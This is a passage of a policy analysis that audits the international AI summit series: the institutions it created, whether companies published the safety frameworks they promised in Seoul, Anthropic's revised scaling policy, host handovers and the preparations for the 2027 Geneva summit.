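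For now, India's grade as a manager is "attempted". The charters have supporters but, judging by the declaration, no staff or money of their own. Nine months is too short to call any of them a failure. The British institute was nine months old in August 2024, when Sunak had just lost office and the institute's future was still uncertain.

### What keeps an institution alive

| Body | Started | Who pays | Who runs it |
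|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | Bletchley, November 2023 | British government | Two directors, within the science department |
| International AI Safety Report | Bletchley, November 2023 | British government, for the secretariat | Yoshua Bengio |
| Network of institutes | Agreed in Seoul, May 2024; first met in November 2024 | Members, through their own institutes | Britain, as coordinator |
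| Current AI | Paris, February 2025 | Governments, foundations and companies | Its own organisation |
| New Delhi charters and shared resources | New Delhi, February 2026 | No joint budget in the declaration | India and volunteers |
| Global Partnership on AI | Announced in 2018, launched in June 2020 | OECD and member governments | OECD, since 2024 |

The three bodies that show the clearest signs of activity are all funded from national budgets. This has practical advantages, though it may seem a disappointing basis for international cooperation. An international fund runs out of money if its donors forget about it, but a government is unlikely to forget a ministry's payroll. The institutes in the network also don't need a shared fund, because each government pays its own staff and sends them to the meetings.

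Technical work also helped, partly for political reasons. The Trump administration would not back a report on the risks of AI, but it stayed in a network that compares ways of testing AI. Measurement is useful to governments whether they want to regulate the AI industry or sell its products abroad. The danger is that members will keep the network together by avoiding every question on which they might disagree, such as what to do when their agreed tests find a dangerous capability.

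Governments seldom announce that they have abandoned an institution, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs. The most reliable are probably that it has no full-time staff, that it has published nothing since its launch, and that its members have never met a second time. Any one of these can mislead. For example, the International AI Safety Report has no regular meeting of ministers but is plainly active. A body that shows all three signs is largely inactive, even if many governments "welcome" it at the next summit.

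The New Delhi network of scientific institutions will be easy to track by these standards. If its scientists have met and published something by the Geneva summit, the network will have started better than many such groups, but it will probably have failed if the Geneva declaration simply takes note of it again.

Much of what has survived depends on Britain, which finances its own institute, provides the secretariat for the report and coordinates the network. One directorate of one department is responsible for a good part of this. So far three prime ministers from two parties have supported it, but a fourth who wanted to save £60 million a year could weaken all three in a single budget. The other members could guard against this by sharing the cost of the report's secretariat, or by passing the coordinator's job to Canada, Japan or Korea while Britain is still there to help.

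## Checking whether summit pledges were kept

Monitoring is part of a manager's work, and pledges need it more than institutions do. People notice when an institute closes because it leaves behind staff and unfinished projects, but a company can drop a promise unnoticed unless someone compares what it did with what it signed.

Checking whether a pledge was kept has to start from its exact wording, because hosts' press releases tend to overstate what participants accepted. It also requires a deadline, evidence that outsiders can see, and someone with the right to inspect what remains private. A pledge without these may still change how a company behaves, but it will be very hard to show that the company broke it. Four pledges from Bletchley and Seoul differ a good deal in how easily they can be checked.

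| Pledge | Deadline | Public evidence | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Paris summit, 10 February 2025 | The framework itself | Anyone |
| Companies stop if they cannot control a severe risk (Seoul) | None | Company policies and reports | The company, and outsiders it chooses to admit |
| Companies support outside testing of their next models (Bletchley) | None | Press reports and test results | The company and the testing institute |
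| Governments work on thresholds for severe risk (Seoul) | Proposals before the Paris summit | Later summit texts | The governments themselves |

### Who published a framework

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later, bringing the total to 20. The best record of what they published comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven companies with a framework. The list is undated, but it includes a draft that xAI issued in February 2025 and does not yet include Nvidia's framework. Eleven is therefore the best estimate of how many companies had a published framework by the deadline, counting xAI's draft.

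METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) counted twelve signatories that had published frameworks, and its December update gave the same figure. The latest count, in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* by the research group SaferAI, is also twelve. That study mentions events of February 2026, so it seems that no further signatory published a framework in the year after the Paris summit.

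Sources disagree about how many companies failed to publish a framework for severe risks, because two cases are ambiguous. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR does not count either document as a framework for severe risks. Six other companies (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) published nothing of the kind. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) adds IBM and Samsung to these six, for a total of eight that failed to publish.

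All three Chinese signatories are among the six. Zhipu's signature in Seoul means much less without a framework. Chinese companies do have domestic AI safety commitments, which resemble the Seoul ones according to an article that METR recommends. They may have felt more bound by the domestic commitments.

### What the frameworks are worth

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise, and gave six of those ten an F. METR's list also has no framework for six of the original signatories, so about four of the ten had probably published something that fell short. The best grade was Anthropic's B-, and thresholds were vague even in the better frameworks.

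In a more detailed study, SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33 and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have done much better without devising new provisions.

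The study measures what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company could also score well for having a threshold, even one too high to be useful. And SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The full reasoning behind each score is public, though, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its place.

Some promises also became weaker after the deadline. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision removed the names of the internal councils that reviewed its decisions. It also allowed the company to consider how little risk a model added to what competitors had already released. The final version of xAI's framework, from August 2025, dropped specific capability thresholds from the February draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the company would have had to explain this if the draft had been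 final.

Counting frameworks also reveals little about whether companies follow them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies hire outsiders to check, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews. Anthropic's commitment covered whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. The Seoul text gives no one a right to inspect anything, and none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

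### Anthropic and the promise to stop

Anthropic wrote the first of these policies in September 2023, and both trackers gave it their highest mark, so its later change of approach is hard for any audit to judge. Under the original policy, if a model reached a certain level of capability, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It made a similar promise in Seoul eight months later.

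Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, now gives two lists of safeguards for each dangerous capability. The first covers what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the second covers what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

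Anthropic's list and the industry list are nearly the same for models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, because Anthropic expects to keep meeting the stricter standard. The lists differ for AI that could do the work of large research teams. For such AI, the industry list requires a strong argument that even groups backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to do ambitious security research, keep full records of its AI development, improve its testing and publish reports. Anthropic says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

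| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for going ahead | The remaining risk stays below a threshold | The company explains why the benefits justify the risks |
| If safeguards are inadequate | Do not develop or deploy the model | No unconditional promise to stop |
| Competitors' behaviour | Not mentioned | Some commitments apply only if competitors do the same |
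| Changing the approach | Allowed, with public reasons | Announced, with public reasons |

The case against Anthropic is that it withdrew its promise to stop, which might have been the hardest one to keep. The Seoul text contains no exception for companies with careless rivals, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard. If every developer waits for the others, none of them will stop. SaferAI reports that researchers have a similar worry about measuring risk against competitors, since one company's lower standard then becomes the baseline for the rest. The Seoul signatories did reserve the right to let their "approaches" evolve, but it is a stretch to say this covers giving up the last resort of stopping.

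Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models pass most of the quick tests, but this is not enough to prove that they are dangerous, and stronger models exist by the time a longer laboratory study ends. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. It added that some of the strictest safeguards may be beyond any single company, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states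 is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

The old promise was also less firm than many people believed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving personal views from inside the company, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. The previous version did contain such a passage. Most other companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" instead of promising to pause, so Anthropic was giving up a commitment that few of its rivals had clearly made.

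The critics are right about the substance, judging by the wording. Anthropic fulfilled the Seoul duty to explain changes in public, much more fully than xAI or Google DeepMind did, but version 3.0 no longer contains the promise to stop that the company accepted in Seoul. Removing the promise did not break it. Anthropic would break it by going ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep below the threshold. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. An audit would most fairly record the promise as "withdrawn, with reasons".

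An auditor would also have to recheck the case as the policy changes. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July 2026. The company keeps the old versions online and marks the changes in most of the new ones, which makes rechecking possible.

### What became of the testing and threshold pledges

The Bletchley plan for testing models before release is harder to audit because it set no date. Three developers had not given Britain's institute early access by April 2024, which was disappointing but, with no deadline, not clearly a breach.

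When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given these problems, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The government was in the best position to say which companies had cooperated, but it also depended on their goodwill for access to the next model. Access seems to have improved since then. In October 2026, Washington was reported to have asked companies to withhold new models from the institute, which was news partly because sharing them had become normal.

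Governments did worse on their own pledge. The UK government said the Seoul Ministerial Statement meant that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". But the statement expressed only an ambition to develop proposals, and the main texts from Paris and New Delhi do not mention even that. Officials may have exchanged proposals in private, but an unpublished threshold would be of little use to companies trying to follow it.

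Governments' failure to agree on thresholds also weakened the companies' commitments. Under the Seoul text in AGORA, companies' thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements" that their home governments have joined, but there was no agreement on thresholds to align with. SaferAI scored all twelve companies below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

### Why companies kept the promise

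A company may have published its framework because of the summit, because it already planned to, or because a law required it. The dates help distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had policies before the Seoul summit opened, so the summit cannot have caused them. Anthropic credits its own example, noting that the other two companies adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account, though the order of events is consistent with it.

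The other nine published theirs only after the summit. xAI's framework is the clearest sign that the deadline mattered, because it appeared in the month it was due and was still a draft. Naver and Cohere also seem unlikely to have written a policy on catastrophic risk by early 2025 if nobody had asked. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul, had published no framework. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the companies most willing to publish were probably also the most willing to sign. Still, the summit probably led to most of the nine frameworks.

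Legal duties came too late to explain why companies published their frameworks by the deadline. In February 2025, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still a draft, and California had not yet passed its law, SB 53. But companies could see that European rules were coming, and some may have decided they would soon need a framework anyway.

The law better explains why frameworks will continue to exist. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show that they comply by signing the code, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though it is not yet clear what would count as a violation. Anthropic lists New York's RAISE Act as another such requirement.

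These laws also drew on the pledges. Velasco and colleagues wrote that the EU's code built on the summits' commitments, while GovAI and Anthropic instead trace the laws back to the companies' own frameworks. Both accounts can be true, since three companies developed the format, the Seoul summit spread it to others, and legislators then had a dozen examples of what they could require. Britain and Korea can claim some credit for the laws, even though neither wrote them.

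Turning pledges into law gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking them. A company can also publish a compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy, as Anthropic did in December 2025. SaferAI found Anthropic's compliance framework less comprehensive than the voluntary policy then in force. Because European signatories send their frameworks to a regulator, a company such as Mistral could satisfy the EU and still be missing from METR's public list.

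### Whether any host kept watch

Britain came closest to monitoring the pledges. After Bletchley, the UK government promised to "act to progress the conclusions" of the summit, and in November 2024 it held the San Francisco conference to help companies write their frameworks. But this help came before the deadline, and the government's web page for the commitments does not show which companies have published their frameworks.

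France was the host when the deadline arrived, but according to RUSI, the French programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks in time for Paris. This removed much of the pressure to keep the pledge on the one day when ministers, journalists and many of the companies were in the same city. Korea had announced the pledge with Britain, but neither Korea nor India is known to have published its own check of whether the companies kept it.

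Instead, METR, the Midas Project and SaferAI counted which pledges were kept. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, used a civil society tracker to describe what happened after the deadline for the Seoul commitments. Such groups are independent of the hosts and can be blunter than a government, but they cannot demand documents or question a chief executive at a summit.

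Velasco and colleagues had proposed meetings between summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments. With far less effort, a host could publish a useful list of the 20 companies with a link to each one's framework, and a blank where there is none. Hosts may be reluctant because they want the same companies to attend and sign the next pledge, and Britain also needs access to their models. On monitoring alone, Britain is rated "attempted" for its work before the deadline, and France "not attempted".

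## Keeping the series going from one host to the next

Only the host government is responsible for an AI summit, which is one reason companies could let a pledge expire unnoticed. The series has no secretariat, membership list or rules for choosing the next venue. Yet governments have kept it going through four summits and several changes of leadership, and they plan two more. So far, each host has acted as the series' manager for about a year and then passed the job on.

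### How a country becomes the host

The first hosts more or less volunteered. Korea and France came forward at Bletchley, and Narendra Modi announced in Paris that India would hold the next summit. Switzerland had to campaign to host the 2027 summit. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), by the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA) and the ministry responsible for communications (UVEK), gives an unusually frank account of the campaign through internal papers, some of them drafts.

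At Bletchley, Albert Rösti, who heads UVEK, had already expressed interest in hosting a summit. At the Paris summit he said that hosting would be a good way to position Switzerland, with its universities and companies, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. Swiss officials had been in touch with the Indian organisers since December 2024, two months before Modi's announcement, so some ministries evidently knew who the next host would be before the public did.

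In June 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, declared that it wanted to host the 2027 summit. The title of its press release, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), was premature because India had not agreed. The departments responsible for communications (UVEK) and foreign affairs (EDA) explained to their colleagues that there was no formal procedure for choosing a host. By custom the current host had a say in where the next summit went, so India would decide. Six months later the two departments were still waiting for India's answer, and they knew that other countries were interested.

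Switzerland therefore helped chair the Indian summit's working groups and planned a joint event with India at the World Economic Forum. The draft budget set aside CHF 130,000 for the bid, most of it for a stand and an event at the New Delhi summit and for travel there. As of 28 January 2026, the final decision was still to be made at the meeting in Delhi, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced there on 19 February, with Modi present, that Geneva would host the next summit. He added that the United Arab Emirates would follow in 2028, as Swissinfo (2026) reported.

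This way of choosing gives candidates a reason to help the current host, and Switzerland learned a lot about running a summit by helping. But it gives the other participants no say, and it tempts a host to favour a successor who will treat its legacy favourably. In October, on a state visit to India, Parmelin praised India's leadership and promised continuity between the two summits, according to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

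The choice of the Emirates for 2028 doesn't fit the custom that each host helps to choose its successor. Under that custom, Switzerland should have helped to choose the 2028 host, but it had only just secured its own summit for 2027. This is a guess, but the early decision may have settled a rivalry over 2027.

### What each handover loses

Every host has put its own team in charge. The people who ran the last summit know which delegation objected to which sentence and which company needed persuading, but they don't work for the next host, which needs this knowledge. Velasco and colleagues add that the early hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety and governance that later ones may lack.

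Hosts have reduced this loss by working with their successors. Britain helped Korea, India co-chaired the Paris summit, and Switzerland joined India's working groups. But each of these arrangements linked only two consecutive hosts. What British and Korean officials learned in 2024 about negotiating with AI companies could reach India only through the French organisers, who had little interest in the subject.

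Guest lists have changed almost as much as the agendas. Korea used Britain's list, France invited ninety countries, and India opened its summit to the public. Switzerland plans to make the core of its summit invitation-only again, with catering for about 2,200 people. A government that doesn't know whether it will be invited next time, or to what kind of meeting, has little reason to assign an experienced official to the series permanently.

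Changing hosts weakens promises most, because the government that collects them is no longer the host when they are due. This happened with the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. No rule requires Switzerland to ask in Geneva for the data on AI use that companies promised in New Delhi.

### Designs for something more permanent

The memo that Velasco and colleagues wrote before the Paris summit is the fullest attempt to solve these problems. It compares options for hosting, a secretariat, participation, the agenda and how often to meet.

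A fixed rotation of hosts is predictable, but a country's turn may come before it is ready. Competitive bidding finds hosts with money and commitment, but it may favour rich countries and cause quarrels. Rotating among regions spreads the opportunity more fairly, though some regions have fewer capable hosts. Two countries can share the work, as in Seoul, but they may get stuck if they disagree. The memo recommends that regions take turns and that countries within each region bid, with the host chosen two years ahead.

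The options for a secretariat range from leaving everything to the host and a small working group to setting up an independent office inside an international organisation. An independent office could handle logistics, keep knowledge from earlier summits and track commitments, which would particularly help hosts with few resources. But it would also restrict the host. Leaders have put effort into these summits partly because they could shape them to suit their own politics, and a standard event might interest them less. Velasco and colleagues therefore prefer a small team that stays from one summit to the next and works with a larger one appointed by the host.

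Summits can involve a small group of countries or a large one, but a small group requires someone to decide which countries count as leaders in AI. The memo proposes two tracks to address this. Track 1 would deal with advanced AI and admit countries that meet published criteria, such as technical capabilities or jurisdiction over leading developers. The largest AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would bring many more countries together to discuss uses of AI in the public interest, and the host would set its agenda.

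The memo proposes connecting the agendas through a troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts plan together. They would work from a multi-year roadmap, which a committee of Track 1 members would keep up to date. Summits would be annual, with smaller meetings of ministers and technical experts in between to check progress.

| Question | Options compared | Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
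|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Fixed rotation, bidding, regional turns, joint hosting | Regional turns, with bids inside each region | Informal bids to the current host |
| Who staffs it? | Host alone, small retained team, independent secretariat | Small retained team | Each host builds its own team |
| Who takes part? | Host's guests, countries meeting set criteria, core group plus guests, all countries | Two tracks | Host's guests |
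| Who sets the agenda? | Host, parallel workstreams, successive hosts, steering committee | Successive hosts, with a shared roadmap | Host, with some informal coordination |
| How often? | Annual with continuing contact, twice a year, annual with interim meetings | Annual with interim meetings | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva |

Governments have adopted some of this by accident. The first six hosts alternate between Europe and Asia, though Africa and the Americas have not yet had a turn. The United Arab Emirates learned about two years ahead that it would host. UVEK and EDA describe "a kind of troika" among successive hosts, but their account of the Swiss bid shows one government seeking another's approval rather than three governments planning together.

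The interval between summits has lengthened when it should have shortened, from about six months before Seoul to nine before Paris and twelve before New Delhi. A sixteen-month gap is long in a field where the International AI Safety Report found even annual publication too slow.

The recommendations also conflict with one another in the case of Geneva. Velasco and colleagues want neutral venues because these make it easier for all the major AI powers to attend, and few countries are more practised at neutrality than Switzerland. But their proposal would let only Track 1 countries bid, and the sixteen likely members they name include the Emirates but not Switzerland. Under these rules the series would have had to turn down one of its best-suited hosts, so it would make sense to let countries outside the core group host too.

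A troika might not have preserved the work that France dropped, either, since the proposal leaves each host with final authority over what its summit produces. The retained team looks more useful, because two or three people with a list of past pledges could have asked every company for its framework in January 2025, whatever the French government wanted to discuss that February. The team would also be cheap and wouldn't need any great power's approval.

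The memo acknowledges that none of these designs can replace political interest. Leaders lost interest in the Global Partnership on AI even though it had staff. For an informal series, the more likely failure is that ministers keep coming but nobody remembers what they agreed.

### Preparations for Geneva

The fifth summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second priority brings back the word "safe", which the New Delhi Declaration omitted. The Swiss government has left the details open because the technology is changing so quickly.

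The Swiss Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti to lead the project in August 2026 (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Earlier hosts chose an investor and government officials for similar jobs. Gianotti is a physicist who ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. There she kept many governments committed to a shared scientific institution, and the summit series needs something similar. But as Delegate of the Federal Council, she works for Switzerland, and her job is tied to this summit.

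The Swiss government expects the main event in Geneva to cost about CHF 6 million. UVEK and EDA put France's costs at €13 million without security, and Britain's at CHF 43 million. The British figure looks too high, since the £27.7 million Britain disclosed was worth roughly CHF 30 million at the time, but Geneva will be much cheaper either way.

One reason is that Switzerland wants ministers to attend instead of heads of government. The two ministries estimated that hosting leaders would add several million francs in security and protocol costs. They admitted that leaders attract more attention, but thought this mattered less in Switzerland, which has no powerful president to showcase. According to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026), Rösti also expects ministers responsible for AI to have more concrete discussions, and he will invite representatives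 of all the previous hosts. He may be right about the discussions, but no president or prime minister will have staked personal prestige on the result, as Sunak and Macron did.

Another saving comes from holding the summit back to back with AI for Good, an annual International Telecommunication Union event that attracts more than 5,000 people to Geneva. Sponsors will cover part of the remaining cost. By December 2025, cantons, companies, foundations and universities had promised CHF 2.5 million, including CHF 1.75 million in writing.

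The Swiss Federal Council says that sponsors will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The sponsorship terms in the internal papers offer sponsors who pay at least CHF 250,000 a place on a panel in the official programme and two seats at the VIP dinner. Such terms are ordinary for a trade conference but a little awkward at a meeting where governments are supposed to discuss rules for some of the sponsors.

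### A promise of stable processes

In July 2026, Rösti said Switzerland wanted to strengthen AI governance by establishing stable and effective processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). This amounts to an offer to act as manager of the series.

The Swiss draft budget of December 2025 covers the bid, the preparations, publicity and the event itself, but has no line for anything after the summit. It allows CHF 85,000 for meetings of about five working groups, which is less than the bid cost and under a quarter of the sum for lunches and coffee. The budget leaves out salaries, so it understates officials' work, and the plans have grown since. But even a tiny secretariat would need money in 2028.

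The "Road to Geneva" events before the summit are open consultations and conferences, many organised by others, and do not amount to the interim meetings that Velasco and colleagues had in mind either. At an early one in April, about 40 people discussed what the summit should achieve, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Such events can supply ideas, but they give ministers no occasion to report on what they promised at the last summit.

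Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reported in September that Rösti wants Geneva to agree on a joint declaration that governments will develop further in the Emirates a year later. This plan is a substantial sign of continuity. If the declaration assigns specific tasks with dates, the next host will inherit a work programme. A serious review in 2028 of old pledges would have to include the Emirates' own Technology Innovation Institute, which signed in Seoul but had published no safety framework by early 2026.

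Swiss politicians disagree about what the declaration should contain. Rösti wants as little regulation as possible and has said that companies should set many of the standards themselves. In early October, members of all six groups in the Swiss parliament argued that being a good host was not enough and that the government needed more resources and an explicit goal, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*.

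Their motions would instruct the government to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and to support an international network for shared safety standards and independent evaluation. On 19 November the government said, without giving reasons, that it was ready to accept the motions, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The National Council, the lower house, votes next.

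Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the government opposed another motion, which would have used the summit to start work towards a legally binding agreement on severe risks. Accepting one proposal and rejecting the other is consistent with Rösti's preference for light rules. It also leaves room to return to the risk thresholds that governments mentioned in Seoul and then dropped.

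Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who helped to sponsor the cross-party motions, writes in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government hesitated at first but has become more ambitious. He hopes Geneva can do for AI what Basel, where regulators negotiate standards for large banks, has done for finance. He also insists that this summit must make the difference, "not the next one or the one after". The urgency is understandable, but the Basel comparison is a reason to expect slower progress. Bankers and regulators have kept meeting there for more than fifty years, and their rules came from many rounds of patient work.

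### The United Nations

The organisers of the Geneva summit also have to show why it is needed alongside newer meetings on AI. The United Nations now has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue met for the first time in July 2026, also in Geneva. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève aura lieu*.

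This takes away the task India gave the summits. A government that wants every country to discuss access to AI can now raise the subject at the UN, where each has a seat by right. The UN also has a better claim to represent the world than the New Delhi summit, despite its impressive ninety signatures. The summits are harder to replace as a place for a smaller group of governments to negotiate with companies about the most capable models, which is how the series began.

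Middle powers still have other work to do at the UN. At the Dialogue, Rösti spoke for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year, and argued for AI rooted in human rights. Building a common position among that many governments is a facilitator's job, and a large assembly needs several states in that role.

The Swiss federal departments UVEK and EDA warned that UN headquarters wanted to move parts of digital policy from Geneva to New York, and that Gulf and European cities were trying to attract international organisations. So Switzerland is hosting the summit partly to defend Geneva as a location for this work. That gives it good reason to care what happens after June 2027, but less reason to care whether the series thrives in Abu Dhabi or Dubai.

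### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI and supply chains, includes Britain, Korea and India, three of the four past hosts. It deals with physical things that AI depends on, and some middle powers have much to offer there. Korea makes memory chips that American companies need, which gives it bargaining power it never had over the wording of a summit declaration.

But the United States leads the group, and members contribute mainly as suppliers. The group has less need for a neutral convener and no prospect of bringing China in. Membership may also make a country less convincing as a go-between when it next hosts a meeting that the United States and China both attend.

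Being a supplier does not guarantee access to the models either. A conference on 10 November, part of the official programme leading up to Geneva, was about this dependence. The organisers' announcement, C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), says that American export controls on frontier models in early 2026 had made the problem urgent for middle powers. Britain had a similar experience in October, when Washington briefly interrupted British testing of new models. Middle powers could use Pax Silica to ask for reliable access in return for chips and minerals, but each will be tempted to ask only for itself.

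### The American–Chinese dialogue

The summit series' most serious competitor is direct dialogue between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A day later, Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

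If the United States and China now talk directly, a host no longer earns the credit that Britain did at Bletchley for getting both to attend. The two governments can also privately discuss matters that neither would raise in front of ninety delegations, such as an AI system that has escaped control. Everyone benefits if these talks prevent a misunderstanding.

However, a quarrel over Taiwan or chips could abruptly close a private channel between two rivals. An annual summit would then again be one of the few places where officials from both countries could meet without either side having to request a meeting. This is a modest reason to continue the series, and it depends on having a host that both sides accept.

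Middle powers may have more to do if the dialogue between Washington and Beijing succeeds. When the Americans and Europeans reached a deal on farm subsidies at Blair House, the wider trade talks still had to turn it into obligations for everyone. Similarly, if Washington and Beijing agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident, other governments would still have to decide whether to use the same definition, how to report their own incidents, and who tells a country that its hospitals or power stations are at risk. The two great powers have little incentive to work that out for others. A summit in Geneva or the Emirates could do it if the organisers had prepared a text and the officials who wrote it were still involved a year later.
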